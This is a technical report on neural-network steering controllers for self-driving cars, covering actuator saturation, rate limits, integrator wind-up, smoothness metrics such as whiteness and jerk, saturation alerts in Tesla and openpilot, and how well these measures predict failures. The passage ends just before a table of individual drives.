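Training constrains a network's output only for inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, a small change in the image can produce a large change in the command. At 40 km/h, a camera taking 30 images a second moves 0.37 m between images, so the correct steering angle barely changes from one to the next. Large jumps in the steering command are therefore a sign that the network is reacting to details that should not matter.

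In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained steering networks on about 460 km of snow-free driving, mostly on gravel roads. The networks used either camera images or images from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The lidar networks drove roughly 4,000 m between interventions in normal conditions, but only 226 to 425 m on snow. The team also noticed that jerky commands often came shortly before an intervention, and suggested that inconsistent commands for nearly identical images may indicate a situation the network cannot handle.

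The camera networks steered off the road immediately in snow and at night, but a software error had swapped the red and blue channels of their images, so the images would have been unfamiliar in any weather. The lidar networks did not have this problem, so their decline on snow is better evidence.

Speed can be unfamiliar too, even on a familiar road. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild used small model cars to show that networks trained on fast driving could not drive slowly, and vice versa. A fast driver has to turn the wheel earlier, so the same view of a bend requires a different command. For networks that receive several images at once, a new speed also changes how much the view shifts from one image to the next. The researchers found unusual activity inside such networks at speeds outside the training range. Testing a new controller at low speed protects the car, but it can cause bad commands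 that would not occur at normal speed.

### Flat gradients at the limit

Designers often keep a command within its range by passing the network's raw output through tanh or by clipping it. Both methods weaken the training signal near the limit. Training works out how a small change in each weight would change the result, and part of that calculation is the slope of the final function. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh², which shrinks rapidly as the raw output grows. With a steering range of 35° either way, as on the example car, the figures are:

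| Raw output | Steering angle with tanh | Slope of tanh | Slope with clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 16.2° | 0.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 33.7° | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 34.8° | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 35.0° | 0.0002 | 0 |

At a raw output of 3, the correction is about a hundred times weaker than at 0, and with clipping it is zero. A badly wrong command may therefore receive almost no direct correction. However, training on other situations changes the same weights and may still bring the output back into range.

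In reinforcement learning, the flat region also suppresses exploration. Suppose training adds random variation of about 0.5 to the raw output. Around a raw output of 0, the steering angles range from roughly −16° to 16°. Around 3, they range only from about 34.5° to 34.9°. Training rarely tests a moderate angle in that situation, so it is unlikely to reveal that one would be better. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, and Seyde and colleagues cite research that links such bonuses to the need for exploration within bounded commands.

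The same thing happens when software clips commands after the network has chosen them. Every command beyond the limit has the same effect and earns the same reward, so the reward gives the network no reason to prefer a slight excess to a huge one. Ju and colleagues' racing network outputs changes in steering and pedal position, which software adds up and clips, much as on Oksanen's tractor. The network also receives the current steering and pedal positions as inputs, so it can at least tell full lock from a position with room to move.

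The MIT racing network clipped its steering in this way, and it often jumped to hard left and hard right. A flat gradient could have caused these jumps, but so could outliers in the data or badly synchronised images. The project's results therefore don't show how much the clipping contributed.

### Delay and control rate

By the time a command takes effect, the image it was based on is out of date. If the total delay is 0.2 s, a car at 30 m/s has travelled 6 m. Imitation learning on recorded images ignores this delay, because the training error doesn't depend on how long the network takes to respond. On the road, delay can turn a reasonable correction into an oscillation. Suppose the example car is 0.3 m to the right of the lane centre and moving left at 1 m/s. With a delay of 0.4 s, it is already 0.1 m to the left of the centre when a command to steer left takes effect. The next correction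 has to be larger and will also be late.

Khalil and Kwon (2023), in *ANEC*, tested a steering network in simulation, deducting a time penalty from its score for each lane departure. The network scored 93% at a maximum speed of 65 km/h but only 77% at 90 km/h. They attribute the drop to delay having a greater effect at higher speed. However, the training data went no higher than 65 km/h, so unfamiliar inputs and the need to steer earlier may explain part of the drop.

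A low control rate causes a related problem. As Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild explain, each command stays in force until the next one, so it can steer the car too far and make it weave around the intended path. Raising the rate reduces this, but if the controller runs much faster than the steering can respond, rapid switching has almost no effect on the car. For example, if the steering has the 0.75 s time constant of Oksanen's tractor and a network alternates between 10° left and 10° right every 0.1 s, the wheels swing only about 0.7° either way. At 10 m/s, this moves the example car sideways by less than a millimetre. With a control step of 0.02 s, the wheels swing by 0.13°.

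A reward based only on the car's position would hardly differ between this chatter and a steady command of zero, so training would do little to remove it. Seyde and colleagues similarly argue that their two-valued controllers coped well with disturbances because the robots' own dynamics smoothed out the jumps. Balesni and colleagues' tests on a real car show the same smoothing. The classification network's commands had a whiteness of 211° per second, compared with 46° per second in the measured steering.

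Leaving the actuator's lag out of the simulator does not solve the problem, because the network then learns to control a car that responds instantly. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one of their racing networks this way. On the real car it steered too late, and its best lap took 6.43 s, compared with 5.56 s for the network trained with the lag. However, it strayed less far beyond the edge of the track than the other network did.

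## What saturation does to control and when it signals failure

Feedback control relies on a larger error producing a larger correction. This stops working when an actuator reaches its limit. The actuator stays where it is, the error grows, and the controller issues larger commands that have no additional effect.

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a sequence of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. The paper's tool, DriveFuzz, automatically varies traffic, weather and road friction to find situations that a driving system cannot handle. In one run, the open-source driving system Autoware was turning left at a junction, but the car did not turn enough. As the car strayed further from the planned path, Autoware steered further left, until the car hit a building. CARLA was at fault because it was not applying the steering commands properly. The effect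 on the feedback loop was the same as if Autoware had reached a steering limit, because extra steering no longer made the car turn more.

### Integrator wind-up

Many controllers add up past errors, so that even a small error eventually produces a correction large enough to remove it. The simplest is the PI controller (proportional-integral):

command = Kp · error + Ki · (error added up over time)

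where Kp and Ki are fixed gains. If the command reaches its limit and the error persists, the sum keeps growing although it can no longer affect the actuator. Engineers call this integrator wind-up, and its main cost comes afterwards.

Suppose the integral part of a controller for the example car adds 2° of wheel angle per second for each metre of error. In a bend, with the steering at its limit, the car runs 0.5 m wide for 3 s, which adds 3° to the stored correction. When the car gets back to the middle of the lane, the 3° remain and shrink only while the error has the opposite sign. The car therefore tends to cross the middle and run wide on the other side. The usual remedy, anti-windup, stops the sum from growing while the actuator is at its limit, or reduces it in proportion to the gap between the command and the actuator's position.

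A network that processes each image separately has no stored sum to wind up, but the software around it may have one. Oksanen's tractor software, for example, adds up steering rates to get a target angle. If the software did not clip this angle, 4 s of commands at 15° per second would raise it to 60°, well past the mechanical stop at 34°. The network would then have to command the opposite rate for 1.7 s before the target returned to 34° and the wheels could start to turn back.

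DriveFuzz found a similar problem with drive torque in Behavior Agent, CARLA's built-in driving system, which uses PID control (a PI controller with a third term for how fast the error is changing). When the car slid on a simulated puddle, its wheels spun without moving it any faster, so the controller kept increasing the torque. When the car reached dry road, it shot forward and went out of control. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of electronic stability control, which would have limited the engine power. They do not work out how much the controller's stored sum contributed, and the fast-spinning wheels alone could have caused some of the sudden acceleration.

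### The delay that a rate limit adds

An actuator at its rate limit still moves, but it falls behind. Suppose the steering command swings smoothly from side to side, faster than the motor can turn the wheels. When the command starts to come back, the wheels have not yet reached it, so they carry on outwards until the two meet. Only then do they reverse. If the command far exceeds the rate limit, the wheel angle becomes a triangular wave that lags behind the command by

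phase lag = arccos(π · R / (2 · A · ω))

where R is the rate limit, A is how far the command swings to each side and ω is its frequency in radians per second. The formula holds once the fastest rate requested is about 1.9 times the limit. For the example car, with a rate limit of 46° per second and one full swing per second, the results are:

| Command swings to each side by | Fastest rate requested | Wheels swing to each side by | Delay |
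|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 31° per second | 5° | None |
| 20° | 126° per second | 11.5° | 0.15 s |
| 30° | 188° per second | 11.5° | 0.19 s |

The delay therefore depends on the size of the command. A controller tested only with small corrections may work well until its first large one, when the steering responds 0.15 s late. Late corrections tend to overshoot, which leads to larger commands and a longer delay.

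Two well-known examples are crashes of the Swedish fighter aircraft JAS 39 Gripen, one when the first prototype was landing at Linköping in February 1989 and the other during a flying display over Stockholm in August 1993. The Gripen is naturally unstable in pitch, so a computer constantly moves its control surfaces to keep it steady. The pilot's stick commands move the same surfaces. Large, rapid stick movements drove the surfaces to their rate limit. The aircraft then responded late, the pilot's corrections fell out of step with its motion, and the computer could not move the surfaces any faster to stabilise it. Saab, the manufacturer, later changed the rate limiters in the software to add less lag.

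A car is more forgiving because it stays stable at ordinary speeds without constant steering, and its driver can slow down. But a learned controller that weaves at the rate limit is, like the pilot, reacting to the results of commands it gave some time ago.

### Commands that average zero but turn the car

A rate limit can also make a car turn when the commands favour neither side. Suppose a network in the example car alternates between +10° (left) and −10° (right) at every 0.1 s step, and the wheels start straight ahead. At 0.8 rad/s they can move 4.6° per step:

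| Step | Command | Wheel angle at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10° | 4.6° |
| 2 | −10° | 0° |
| 3 | +10° | 4.6° |
| 4 | −10° | 0° |

The wheels swing between 0° and 4.6° and never point right. Their average angle is 2.3°, which at 10 m/s gives an average lateral acceleration of

10² · tan(2.3°) / 2.8 ≈ 1.4 m/s²

After one second the car is 0.7 m to the left of its original line, although the commands average zero.

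The direction of the drift depends only on the wheels' starting angle and the first command. If the network had started with −10°, the car would have drifted right. If the wheels had started at 3°, they would have swung between 3° and 7.6°. Steering that only lags does not behave this way, because a lag, unlike a rate limit, preserves the average of its input.

The drift would appear in the network's camera images, and the network might respond by commanding −20° instead of −10°. This would change nothing, because the wheels already turn right as fast as they can during that step. Commanding right for two steps in a row would help, as would reducing the swings to 2° either way, which the motor can follow exactly.

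### Measuring saturation

To measure saturation in a log, engineers must decide which limit they mean and how close to it a command has to be to count as saturated. The alternating commands show how much the choice of limit matters. Four measures are useful.

| Measure | Definition | In the alternating example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps at the limit | Saturated steps divided by all steps | 100% for the rate limit, 0% for the 35° stop |
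| Longest saturated run | Longest unbroken series of saturated steps, in seconds | The entire drive for the rate limit |
| Remaining margin | 1 − abs(value) / limit | Zero for the rate limit, 71% for the 35° stop |
| Gap between command and realised motion | Absolute difference between the commanded and measured values | 5.4° and 10° in turn, 7.7° on average |

Checking this drive only against the steering stops would reveal no problem. The margin also depends on speed. At 10 m/s, the example car's tyres can hold a steering angle of about 14°, so a 10° command leaves less than 30% of that angle unused, not 71%.

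The share of saturated steps doesn't show whether they were consecutive, but the length of the longest run does. In a 30 s drive, 10% saturation could mean thirty separate steps of 0.1 s, which would barely affect the car's motion, or a continuous 3 s in which the car cannot steer any further into a bend.

The gap between command and response is the most general measure because it also detects a broken actuator or a simulator that ignores commands. But steering that works normally also shows a gap while it catches up with a new command. A fair test therefore compares the wheel angle with the angle the steering should have reached, given its normal delay and lag. For tyre saturation, the test has to use yaw rate or lateral acceleration instead.

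### Saturation alerts in production cars

Tesla's cars have separate alerts for steering angle and steering rate. According to Tessie's *APP_w040_autopilotAngleSaturated*, a page from an app for Tesla owners, the angle alert appears when the Autopilot driver-assistance system requests a steering angle above the limit for the car's current speed. Autopilot then disengages and a chime sounds. Because the limit varies with speed, the alert avoids the main weakness of a fixed angle threshold.

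The rate alert only limits Autopilot's functions temporarily, and Tessie's *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated* lists fast driving on sharp curves as a possible cause. But the page describes the trigger both as the rate that Autopilot requests and as the car's current steering rate over the last 250 ms. These differ most when the motor cannot keep up. A log of requested rates would show an impossible command, while a log of measured rates might show only a motor running at full speed. Tessie classes both alerts as extremely rare, but that may be because their thresholds are high.

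comma.ai's openpilot makes the same distinction. A layout for plotting its logs, posted on GitHub in 2022, shows "rate limited" and "saturated" as separate curves.

The openpilot software reports saturation only if it lasts. On cars that accept torque requests, versions of the code from around 2024 count a step as saturated if the requested torque is at its maximum. On cars that accept angle requests, they count a step as saturated if the steering wheel is more than 2.5° from the requested angle. A timer runs up during saturated steps and down during all others, and openpilot reports saturation when the timer reaches its limit, which takes up to about a second depending on the car. Steps don't count as saturated below 10 m/s, while the driver is turning the wheel, or when another part of the software has already cut the command.

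Even then, openpilot alerts the driver only if the lateral acceleration commanded by the network is more than 1 m/s² and at least 20% more than the car is achieving. The display then shows a message to take control because the turn exceeds the steering limit. Steering at maximum torque does not trigger the alert if the car still gets round the bend.

comma.ai's automated test of the saturation flag, which Qodo's *Testing Lateral Control Saturation Behavior in openpilot* reproduces, covers three types of steering controller, one each for a Honda, a Toyota and a Nissan. The simulated car travels at 30 m/s with the driver's hands off the wheel, and the test requests a curvature of 1 per metre. That is a circle of 1 m radius, with a lateral acceleration of 900 m/s², about a hundred times what tyres can hold. After 1,000 updates, or 10 s of driving, each controller must report saturation. The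 test confirms that the flag responds to an absurd and lasting demand, but it does not measure how often the flag appears in ordinary bends or how early it comes before a real failure.

### Detecting tyres at their limit

Tyres saturate too, but no sensor measures this directly. Well within the limit, lateral acceleration rises almost in proportion to wheel angle. Under the bicycle model, each extra degree adds about 2.5 m/s² for the example car at 20 m/s. Near the limit of the front tyres, the curve flattens and another degree may add almost nothing. *Method to Effectively Predict Tire Saturation for Evasive Steering* (2026), a General Motors patent text reposted by longform.social, compares the current slope between wheel angle and lateral acceleration with a simplified tyre model to predict how close the tyres are to saturation.

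Another General Motors patent, *Methods and systems for vehicle lateral force control* (Chen, Kasaiezadeh Mahabadi and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that detects tyre saturation from pneumatic trail. This is the distance between the centre of the tyre's contact patch and the point where the sideways force acts. The trail shrinks as a tyre approaches its limit, which is why steering can feel light just before a car slides. The system estimates the trail from sensor readings and compares it with a threshold.

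DriveFuzz avoids detailed tyre models because it has to work on many vehicles. It checks for understeer, in which the front tyres lose grip and the car turns less than the steering angle should produce, and oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more. It uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no, to combine steering wheel angle, forward speed, yaw rate and lateral acceleration into understeer and oversteer scores between 0 and 1. DriveFuzz counts any simulation frame with a score of at least 0.4.

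DriveFuzz's main sign of understeer is a drop in lateral acceleration while the steering wheel is turned by more than 10° and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h. For oversteer, it uses yaw rate and sudden changes in steering and lateral acceleration, which it finds by comparing lightly and heavily smoothed versions of each signal.

Kim and colleagues tested DriveFuzz's understeer and oversteer detectors by placing slippery puddles in the simulator. In the understeer test, the car entered a puddle at frame 150 while turning left and left it at frame 220. DriveFuzz flagged frames 177, 178 and 197. In the oversteer test, the car entered a puddle at frame 58, and DriveFuzz flagged frames 108 and 114, when the rear swung round and then slid further. The detectors caught both slides but flagged only a few frames of each, so the number of flagged frames is a poor measure of how long a car was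 out of control. The researchers caused both slides deliberately, so the tests don't measure the false-alarm rate for understeer or oversteer in normal driving.

DriveFuzz guides its search by adding the counts to the numbers of hard accelerations, hard braking events and hard turns, plus a term that grows as the car gets closer to other road users. It then varies the scenario with the worst total. In six-hour tests of Autoware, repeated three times, it found an average of 19 failures with this guidance and 10 without. This supports using rough driving as a clue to where failures lie, but it is weak evidence about tyre saturation in particular, because the failures came from three faults in how Autoware avoids moving vehicles and pedestrians, and the distance term alone could have led the search towards them.

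### Proving stability with saturated steering

Saturation reduces the range of situations from which a controller can recover, but it does not always make the controller fail. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) calculates a part of that range in which recovery is certain, first for a pendulum balanced upright by a motor and then for a car.

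The pendulum's motor can apply at most 0.7 N m. Gravity pulls the pendulum over with a torque of 0.74 N m times the sine of its angle from upright, so no controller can bring it back from rest at more than about 72°. A controller's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns the pendulum to upright. The method finds an ellipsoid inside this region, and for the pendulum it considers only angles up to 42°.

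The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning to keep the car in its lane at a constant 28 m/s. The network has two layers of 32 tanh units. Its inputs are the car's sideways position and heading error, along with their rates of change. Its output is a front-wheel angle, which the simulation clips at 30°.

An exact analysis of so many curved functions would be very hard, so the proof replaces each with simple bounds. For inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, tanh(x) lies between 0.895 · x and x. The same approach works for clipping. If the network could request at most 40°, for example, the clipped angle would be between 75% and 100% of the request.

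A solver then looks for a matrix P that defines an energy-like quantity

V(x) = xᵀ · P · x

where x is the list of the four inputs, all zero when the car is exactly on course. V must fall at every step for every behaviour that the bounds allow. It must also be the case that whenever V is at most 1, the inputs to the first layer stay within the range for which the bounds hold. If the solver finds such a P, any car that starts with V at or below 1 stays in that region and settles on course. The proof also covers some error in the steering itself, by letting the wheel angle differ from the clipped command by up to about 10%, with unknown linear dynamics.

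The diagonal entries of the resulting P add up to 2.9, so a car with no heading error and no sideways motion is certain to recover from an offset of at least 0.59 m (1/√2.9) to either side. Yin and colleagues obtained this certified region by also using bounds on the slope of tanh. Without those bounds, the region has only a little over half the volume. A car outside the region may still recover, but the proof does not cover it.

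The certificate depends heavily on the vehicle model. In the model, the tyres' sideways force grows in proportion to slip angle without limit, but real tyres on the example car could hold only about 1.8° of steering at 28 m/s. They would saturate long before the steering reached its 30° clip, and the proof covers only the steering saturation. The proof also assumes a straight road, although the network was trained on bends with radii down to 200 m, and it includes neither a rate limit nor errors in measuring the car's position. For a network that steers from camera images, a comparable proof would have to cover how the image changes as the car moves.

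### False alarms and missed failures

A saturated command is sometimes the best one a controller can give. If a lorry blocks the road ahead, the example car at 30 m/s can stop in 51 m by braking at the limit of grip, but needs 150 m at a comfortable 3 m/s². The emergency stop lasts 3.4 s, so it appears in the log as 34 saturated steps in a row. A test based on the longest saturated run would rate this stop worse than gentle braking that ends in a collision. Turning the wheel to full lock in a tight parking space also saturates the steering command, and is harmless.

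Saturation counts also depend on where engineers set the limit. A stricter limiter after the network clips more commands, so two cars running the same controller can have very different saturation rates.

With a tanh output, the command never exceeds the limit, so a log of commands contains no angles beyond the steering's range, and raw outputs of 3 and 5 look almost the same. Recording the raw output before tanh reveals the difference, and a command threshold slightly inside the example car's 35° limit, such as 34.3°, catches any raw output above about 2.3. The raw output has no physical unit, and its scale can change each time the network is trained, so a value of 5 doesn't mean five times the maximum angle. For networks that choose from a grid of fixed commands, clipping can make several choices identical, which also hides how far the chosen command exceeded the limit.

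Many failures involve no saturation. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone painting a false curved lane on a straight road. A car that follows it smoothly onto the pavement would get a good driving-quality score. This kind of test also fails to detect a constant small steering error.

Even a sensitive alarm will be wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 segments of driving ends in a failure, and that a saturation alarm goes off in 90% of these and in 2% of normal segments. In 100,000 segments:

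| | Segments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4%, would be correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

Whether 4% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Engineers looking for failures in recorded drives would have to review only 2% of the segments to find 90% of the failures. But a car that handed control back to its driver at each alarm would do so unnecessarily about 20 times for every real failure, and the driver might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

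A second condition can help, as with openpilot's requirement that the car is also turning less than requested. If a second check confirmed 80% of the correct alarms in this invented example but only 5% of the false ones, 72 correct and about 100 false alarms would remain, so 42% of alarms would be correct. However, the system would now miss 28 of the 100 failures instead of 10. The second check also has to add information that the first lacks, because two checks that both respond to hard cornering would mostly raise the same false alarms.

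## How smoothness is measured and how well it predicts failure

A controller can steer badly without reaching a limit if its commands jump about within the permitted range. Engineers can measure this from a log of the commands and the time between them, without knowing what the steering motor or the tyres can do. Different measures of smoothness can give very different results for the same drive.

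### Whiteness, continuity error and steering reversals

Tampuu and colleagues calculate whiteness, the root mean square rate of change of a steering signal, as

W = √( (1/D) · Σ (δPᵢ / δt)² )

where δPᵢ is the change in steering angle at step i, δt is the length of a step and D is the number of steps. The result is in degrees per second. Because the formula squares each change, one large jump counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same angle.

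Chen, Palanisamy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks*, use a close relative, the mean continuity error:

MCE = √( (1/(N − 1)) · Σ (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)² )

where aᵢ is the predicted angle for image i and N is the number of images. This is whiteness without the division by time, so the result is in degrees.

The steering reversal rate comes from research on human drivers. It measures how often the steering changes direction by more than a chosen angle, called the gap. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, found it in 17 papers on human driving.

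The three measures treat simple steering patterns differently. Each row below has five angles, 0.1 s apart:

| Steering angles | Whiteness | Mean continuity error | Reversals with a 1° gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4° (ramp) | 10°/s | 1° | 0 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2, 0° (oscillation) | 20°/s | 2° | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4° (single jump) | 20°/s | 2° | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0° (constant) | 0°/s | 0° | 0 |

For the single jump, the rates of change are 0, 0, 0 and 40° per second. The mean of their squares is 400, and the square root of that is 20° per second. The oscillation has four changes of 20° per second, so it gets the same score.

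Whiteness therefore cannot distinguish the oscillation from the jump, although they would affect a car very differently. Suppose these are front-wheel angles and the example car is travelling at 30 m/s. The jump to 4° is two and a half times the largest angle the tyres can hold. Slow steering would turn the oscillation into a fairly steady 1°, a hard but possible turn. Counting reversals separates the two patterns but misses the jump. The count also depends on the gap, and with a gap of 3° the oscillation has no reversals either.

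A network that always outputs 0° gets a perfect score on all three measures and leaves the road at the first bend. If the example car is 1.8 m wide and enters an 80 m bend from the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it crosses the lane line after about 12 m. Tampuu and colleagues warn about this weakness and recommend combining whiteness with a measure of error.

Whiteness also depends on the sampling rate. A command that alternates by 1° at every step has a whiteness of 10° per second with steps of 0.1 s, but 30° per second with steps of 0.033 s. A steady ramp has the same whiteness at both rates. When two networks run at different rates, jitter of the same size therefore raises whiteness more in the faster one.

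The mean continuity error has the opposite problem, because a given rate of steering produces smaller changes between images when the images are closer together in time. Chen and colleagues recorded simulated driving at 10 images a second but sampled it at two a second. A continuity error of 0.27° would correspond to a steering rate of 2.7° per second at 10 images a second, but about 0.5° per second at two images a second.

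Tampuu and colleagues' networks output steering wheel angles, so with a 15:1 steering ratio a whiteness of 60° per second is only 4° per second at the front wheels.

### Weighting by frequency

Another approach is to split a command signal into waves of different frequencies, using a calculation called the fast Fourier transform. Engineers often look for the strongest high-frequency peak. Mysore and colleagues found that the outputs of neural networks did not always have a distinct peak, because the fluctuations could spread across the whole range. Their measure therefore combines all frequencies:

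Sm = (2 / (n · fs)) · Σ Mᵢ · fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and fs is the sampling frequency. A higher score means a rougher signal. With a control step of 0.1 s, fs is 10 Hz and the highest frequency that the calculation can detect is 5 Hz.

Because of the weighting, a command that swings by 1° to each side five times a second scores ten times as high as one that swings equally far once every two seconds. Whiteness gives a similar result, about 20° per second for the faster swing and 2.2° per second for the slower one.

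Even if the front wheels followed both commands exactly, at 20 m/s the fast swing would move the example car only about 2.5 mm to each side, while the slow one would move it 25 cm. For the same steering amplitude, sideways movement falls with the square of the frequency, so both measures give the most weight to the fluctuations that move the car least.

A high score can still be a sign that a network responds inconsistently or that an actuator will wear out. Mysore and colleagues say that higher scores typically mean more expensive actuation, which doesn't imply that they predict crashes. They also warn that scores from different control problems aren't necessarily comparable.

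### Jerk in the plan and jerk on the road

Smoothness is harder to define for a network that outputs a sequence of future commands. Each sequence may be smooth, but the car usually carries out only its first command before the network produces a new one. Ceresini and colleagues therefore measure forward jerk in two ways:

planned jerk = average of abs(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) · f

driven jerk = average of abs(a₁ at the next step − a₁ at this step) · f

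Here aᵢ is the i-th acceleration in a planned sequence, a₁ is the first acceleration in each plan and f is the replanning frequency, 20 Hz. Suppose one plan holds an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² throughout and the next holds 1.1 m/s². Both plans have zero jerk, but the car receives commands of 1.0 and then 1.1 m/s², a jerk of 2 m/s³.

In simulated driving on the kinds of road it was trained on, the planner's jerk averaged 0.07 m/s³ within its plans and 1.32 m/s³ from one executed command to the next, about 19 times as much. Ceresini and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, an overhead picture of the scene. The network processes each picture without using earlier ones.

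A smooth plan is therefore poor evidence of a smooth drive. Even the driven figure comes from commanded accelerations rather than the car's simulated motion, which would be smoother because of the vehicle's response. Neither formula includes steering, so a planner could weave from side to side and score zero on both.

### Comfort scores in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Two widely used benchmarks for driving planners, nuPlan and NAVSIM, include smoothness in their overall scores. Both use all-or-nothing comfort tests: a planner gets full marks if its motion stays within every bound and none if it breaks one. The designers of nuPlan based the bounds on human driving, and NAVSIM adopted them. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, which documents a version of the NAVSIM score for the open-source driving system, lists the values:

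| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | up to 4.89 m/s² either way |
| Jerk, forward and lateral combined | up to 8.37 m/s³ |
| Forward jerk | up to 4.13 m/s³ either way |
| Yaw rate | up to 0.95 rad/s (54°/s) either way |
| Yaw acceleration | up to 1.93 rad/s² either way |

These bounds are looser than some driver-assistance rules. The lateral acceleration limit is over 60% higher than the 3 m/s² that UN Regulation No 171 sets for cars keeping their lane, so a planner can pass the comfort test while cornering harder than the regulation normally allows.

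Comfort has only a small influence on the overall score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out nuPlan's formula for closed-loop driving:

score = (product of the penalties) × (weighted average of the other marks)

The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving into oncoming traffic and making too little progress. Any of them can reduce the whole score to zero. The weighted average combines time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A planner that does everything else perfectly but fails on comfort still scores 14/16, or 0.875.

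This scoring sensibly favors an emergency stop over a collision. Braking at 8.8 m/s² exceeds the comfort bound by a factor of two but can still score up to 0.875, while braking gently and hitting another vehicle scores zero.

The first version of NAVSIM has fewer components, and comfort has a weight of 2 out of 12. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, tested a planner that simply continues straight ahead at its current speed. On a selection of difficult scenes, the results out of 100 were:

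| | Straight ahead at constant speed | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 100 | 99.9 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 68.6 | 100 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 59.3 | 100 |
| Overall score | 22.4 | 94.9 |

The researchers had removed scenes in which the simple planner did well, which partly explains its low overall score. Before the removal, it scored 78.7 overall. Its comfort score was 100 both before and after, slightly above the human's. This is another case of constant steering output scoring well on comfort, here on a benchmark that researchers use to compare real planners.

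The first version also could not detect jumps from one plan to the next, because it takes only one plan per scene and simulates 4 s of driving along it with a tracking controller. The supplementary material for *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests in the second version that deal with transitions.

"History comfort" puts 1.5 s of the human driver's recorded motion in front of the plan and applies the nuPlan bounds to the whole. In one example, most quantities stay within bounds but yaw acceleration exceeds its limit at the moment the planner takes over. "Extended comfort" compares two successive plans over the period that both cover. For each of four quantities, it calculates

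difference = √( (1/T) · Σ (current plan − previous plan)² )

where T is the number of time steps in the overlap. The limits are 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration. A plan that exceeds any of them gets no marks for this test.

Each of the two tests has a weight of 2 out of 16, so a planner that fails both but is otherwise perfect scores 0.75. These weights reflect the designers' judgement of how much smoothness should count, not an estimate of how much rough driving raises the risk of a crash.

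### Seventeen drives on rally roads

Tampuu and colleagues tested the link between smoothness and failure on a real car. Their steering networks drove a Lexus in both directions along 4.3 km of an Estonian rally track, at 80% of a human driver's speed at each point. The team calculated the distance driven per intervention, excluding interventions at junctions or for oncoming cars.

The analysis covers 17 drives by eight networks, four using camera images and four using lidar. By mistake, four camera drives had the red and blue channels swapped, and four lidar drives used a sensor that had been moved from the centre of the roof to the front. These mistakes helped the analysis by providing a wide range of good and bad driving.

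The team also ran each network on recordings of a human driving the same track in a similar season with similar sensor conditions, to measure its whiteness and average steering error without letting it drive. The next table gives the correlation of each measure with distance per intervention. A negative value means higher scores go with more frequent interventions. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out the two drives without interventions.

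| Measure | All 17 drives | Without the two drives |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error on recordings | −0.76 | −0.78 |
| Whiteness on recordings | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Both combined | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| Whiteness of the realised wheel angle on the road | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Whiteness of the network's output on the road | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| Average distance from a human driver's path | −0.56 | −0.81 |
| Share of time more than 1 m from that path | −0.06 | −0.61 |

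Whiteness measured on recordings predicted interventions about as well as steering error did, with no statistically significant difference between them. Unlike steering error, whiteness can be calculated without human steering angles. Putting the two measures on the same scale and adding them gave the strongest correlation with interventions. But the improvement over steering error alone was not significant either (p = 0.16), so the data do not establish that adding whiteness improves the prediction.

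The two drives without interventions have no exact distance per intervention. The team set it to 10 km, although each drive covered only about 8.5 km. One of the two was a repeat by a lidar network that had needed two interventions the first time, so its result on the same road rose from 4.2 km to 10 km. With so few interventions, chance has a large effect on the correlations.

The correlation of −0.72 comes from 17 drives that are not independent, because the same networks appear more than once and all the drives used one stretch of road. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be wide, from about −0.89 to −0.37. The camera networks also ran at 0.033 s steps and the lidar networks at 0.1 s, which makes their whiteness figures hard to compare.

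Smoothness may affect when safety drivers intervene. A driver who feels the steering wheel twitch may take over earlier than one whose car is drifting smoothly towards the edge of the road. Some of the correlation found on the road could therefore reflect what alarms safety drivers rather than what would have led to a crash. Whiteness measured on recordings is less open to this objection but not free of it, because a network that is jerky on recordings will probably be jerky on the road as well.

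The column headings for on-road whiteness in the paper's tables are probably swapped, and the figures in this report assume they are. As printed, the tables give 18 to 41° per second for the networks' outputs and 34 to 110° per second for the realised wheel angle, which would mean that the steering mechanism made the signal rougher. Balesni and colleagues measured the reverse on a real car. The larger figures also reproduce the correlation of −0.56 that the paper's text reports for the outputs.

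### Smooth drives that failed

Individual drives show how misleading a smoothness score can be. The first two rows of this table are drives from May 2022. The third is an earlier drive by the same lidar network with its sensor in the original position.

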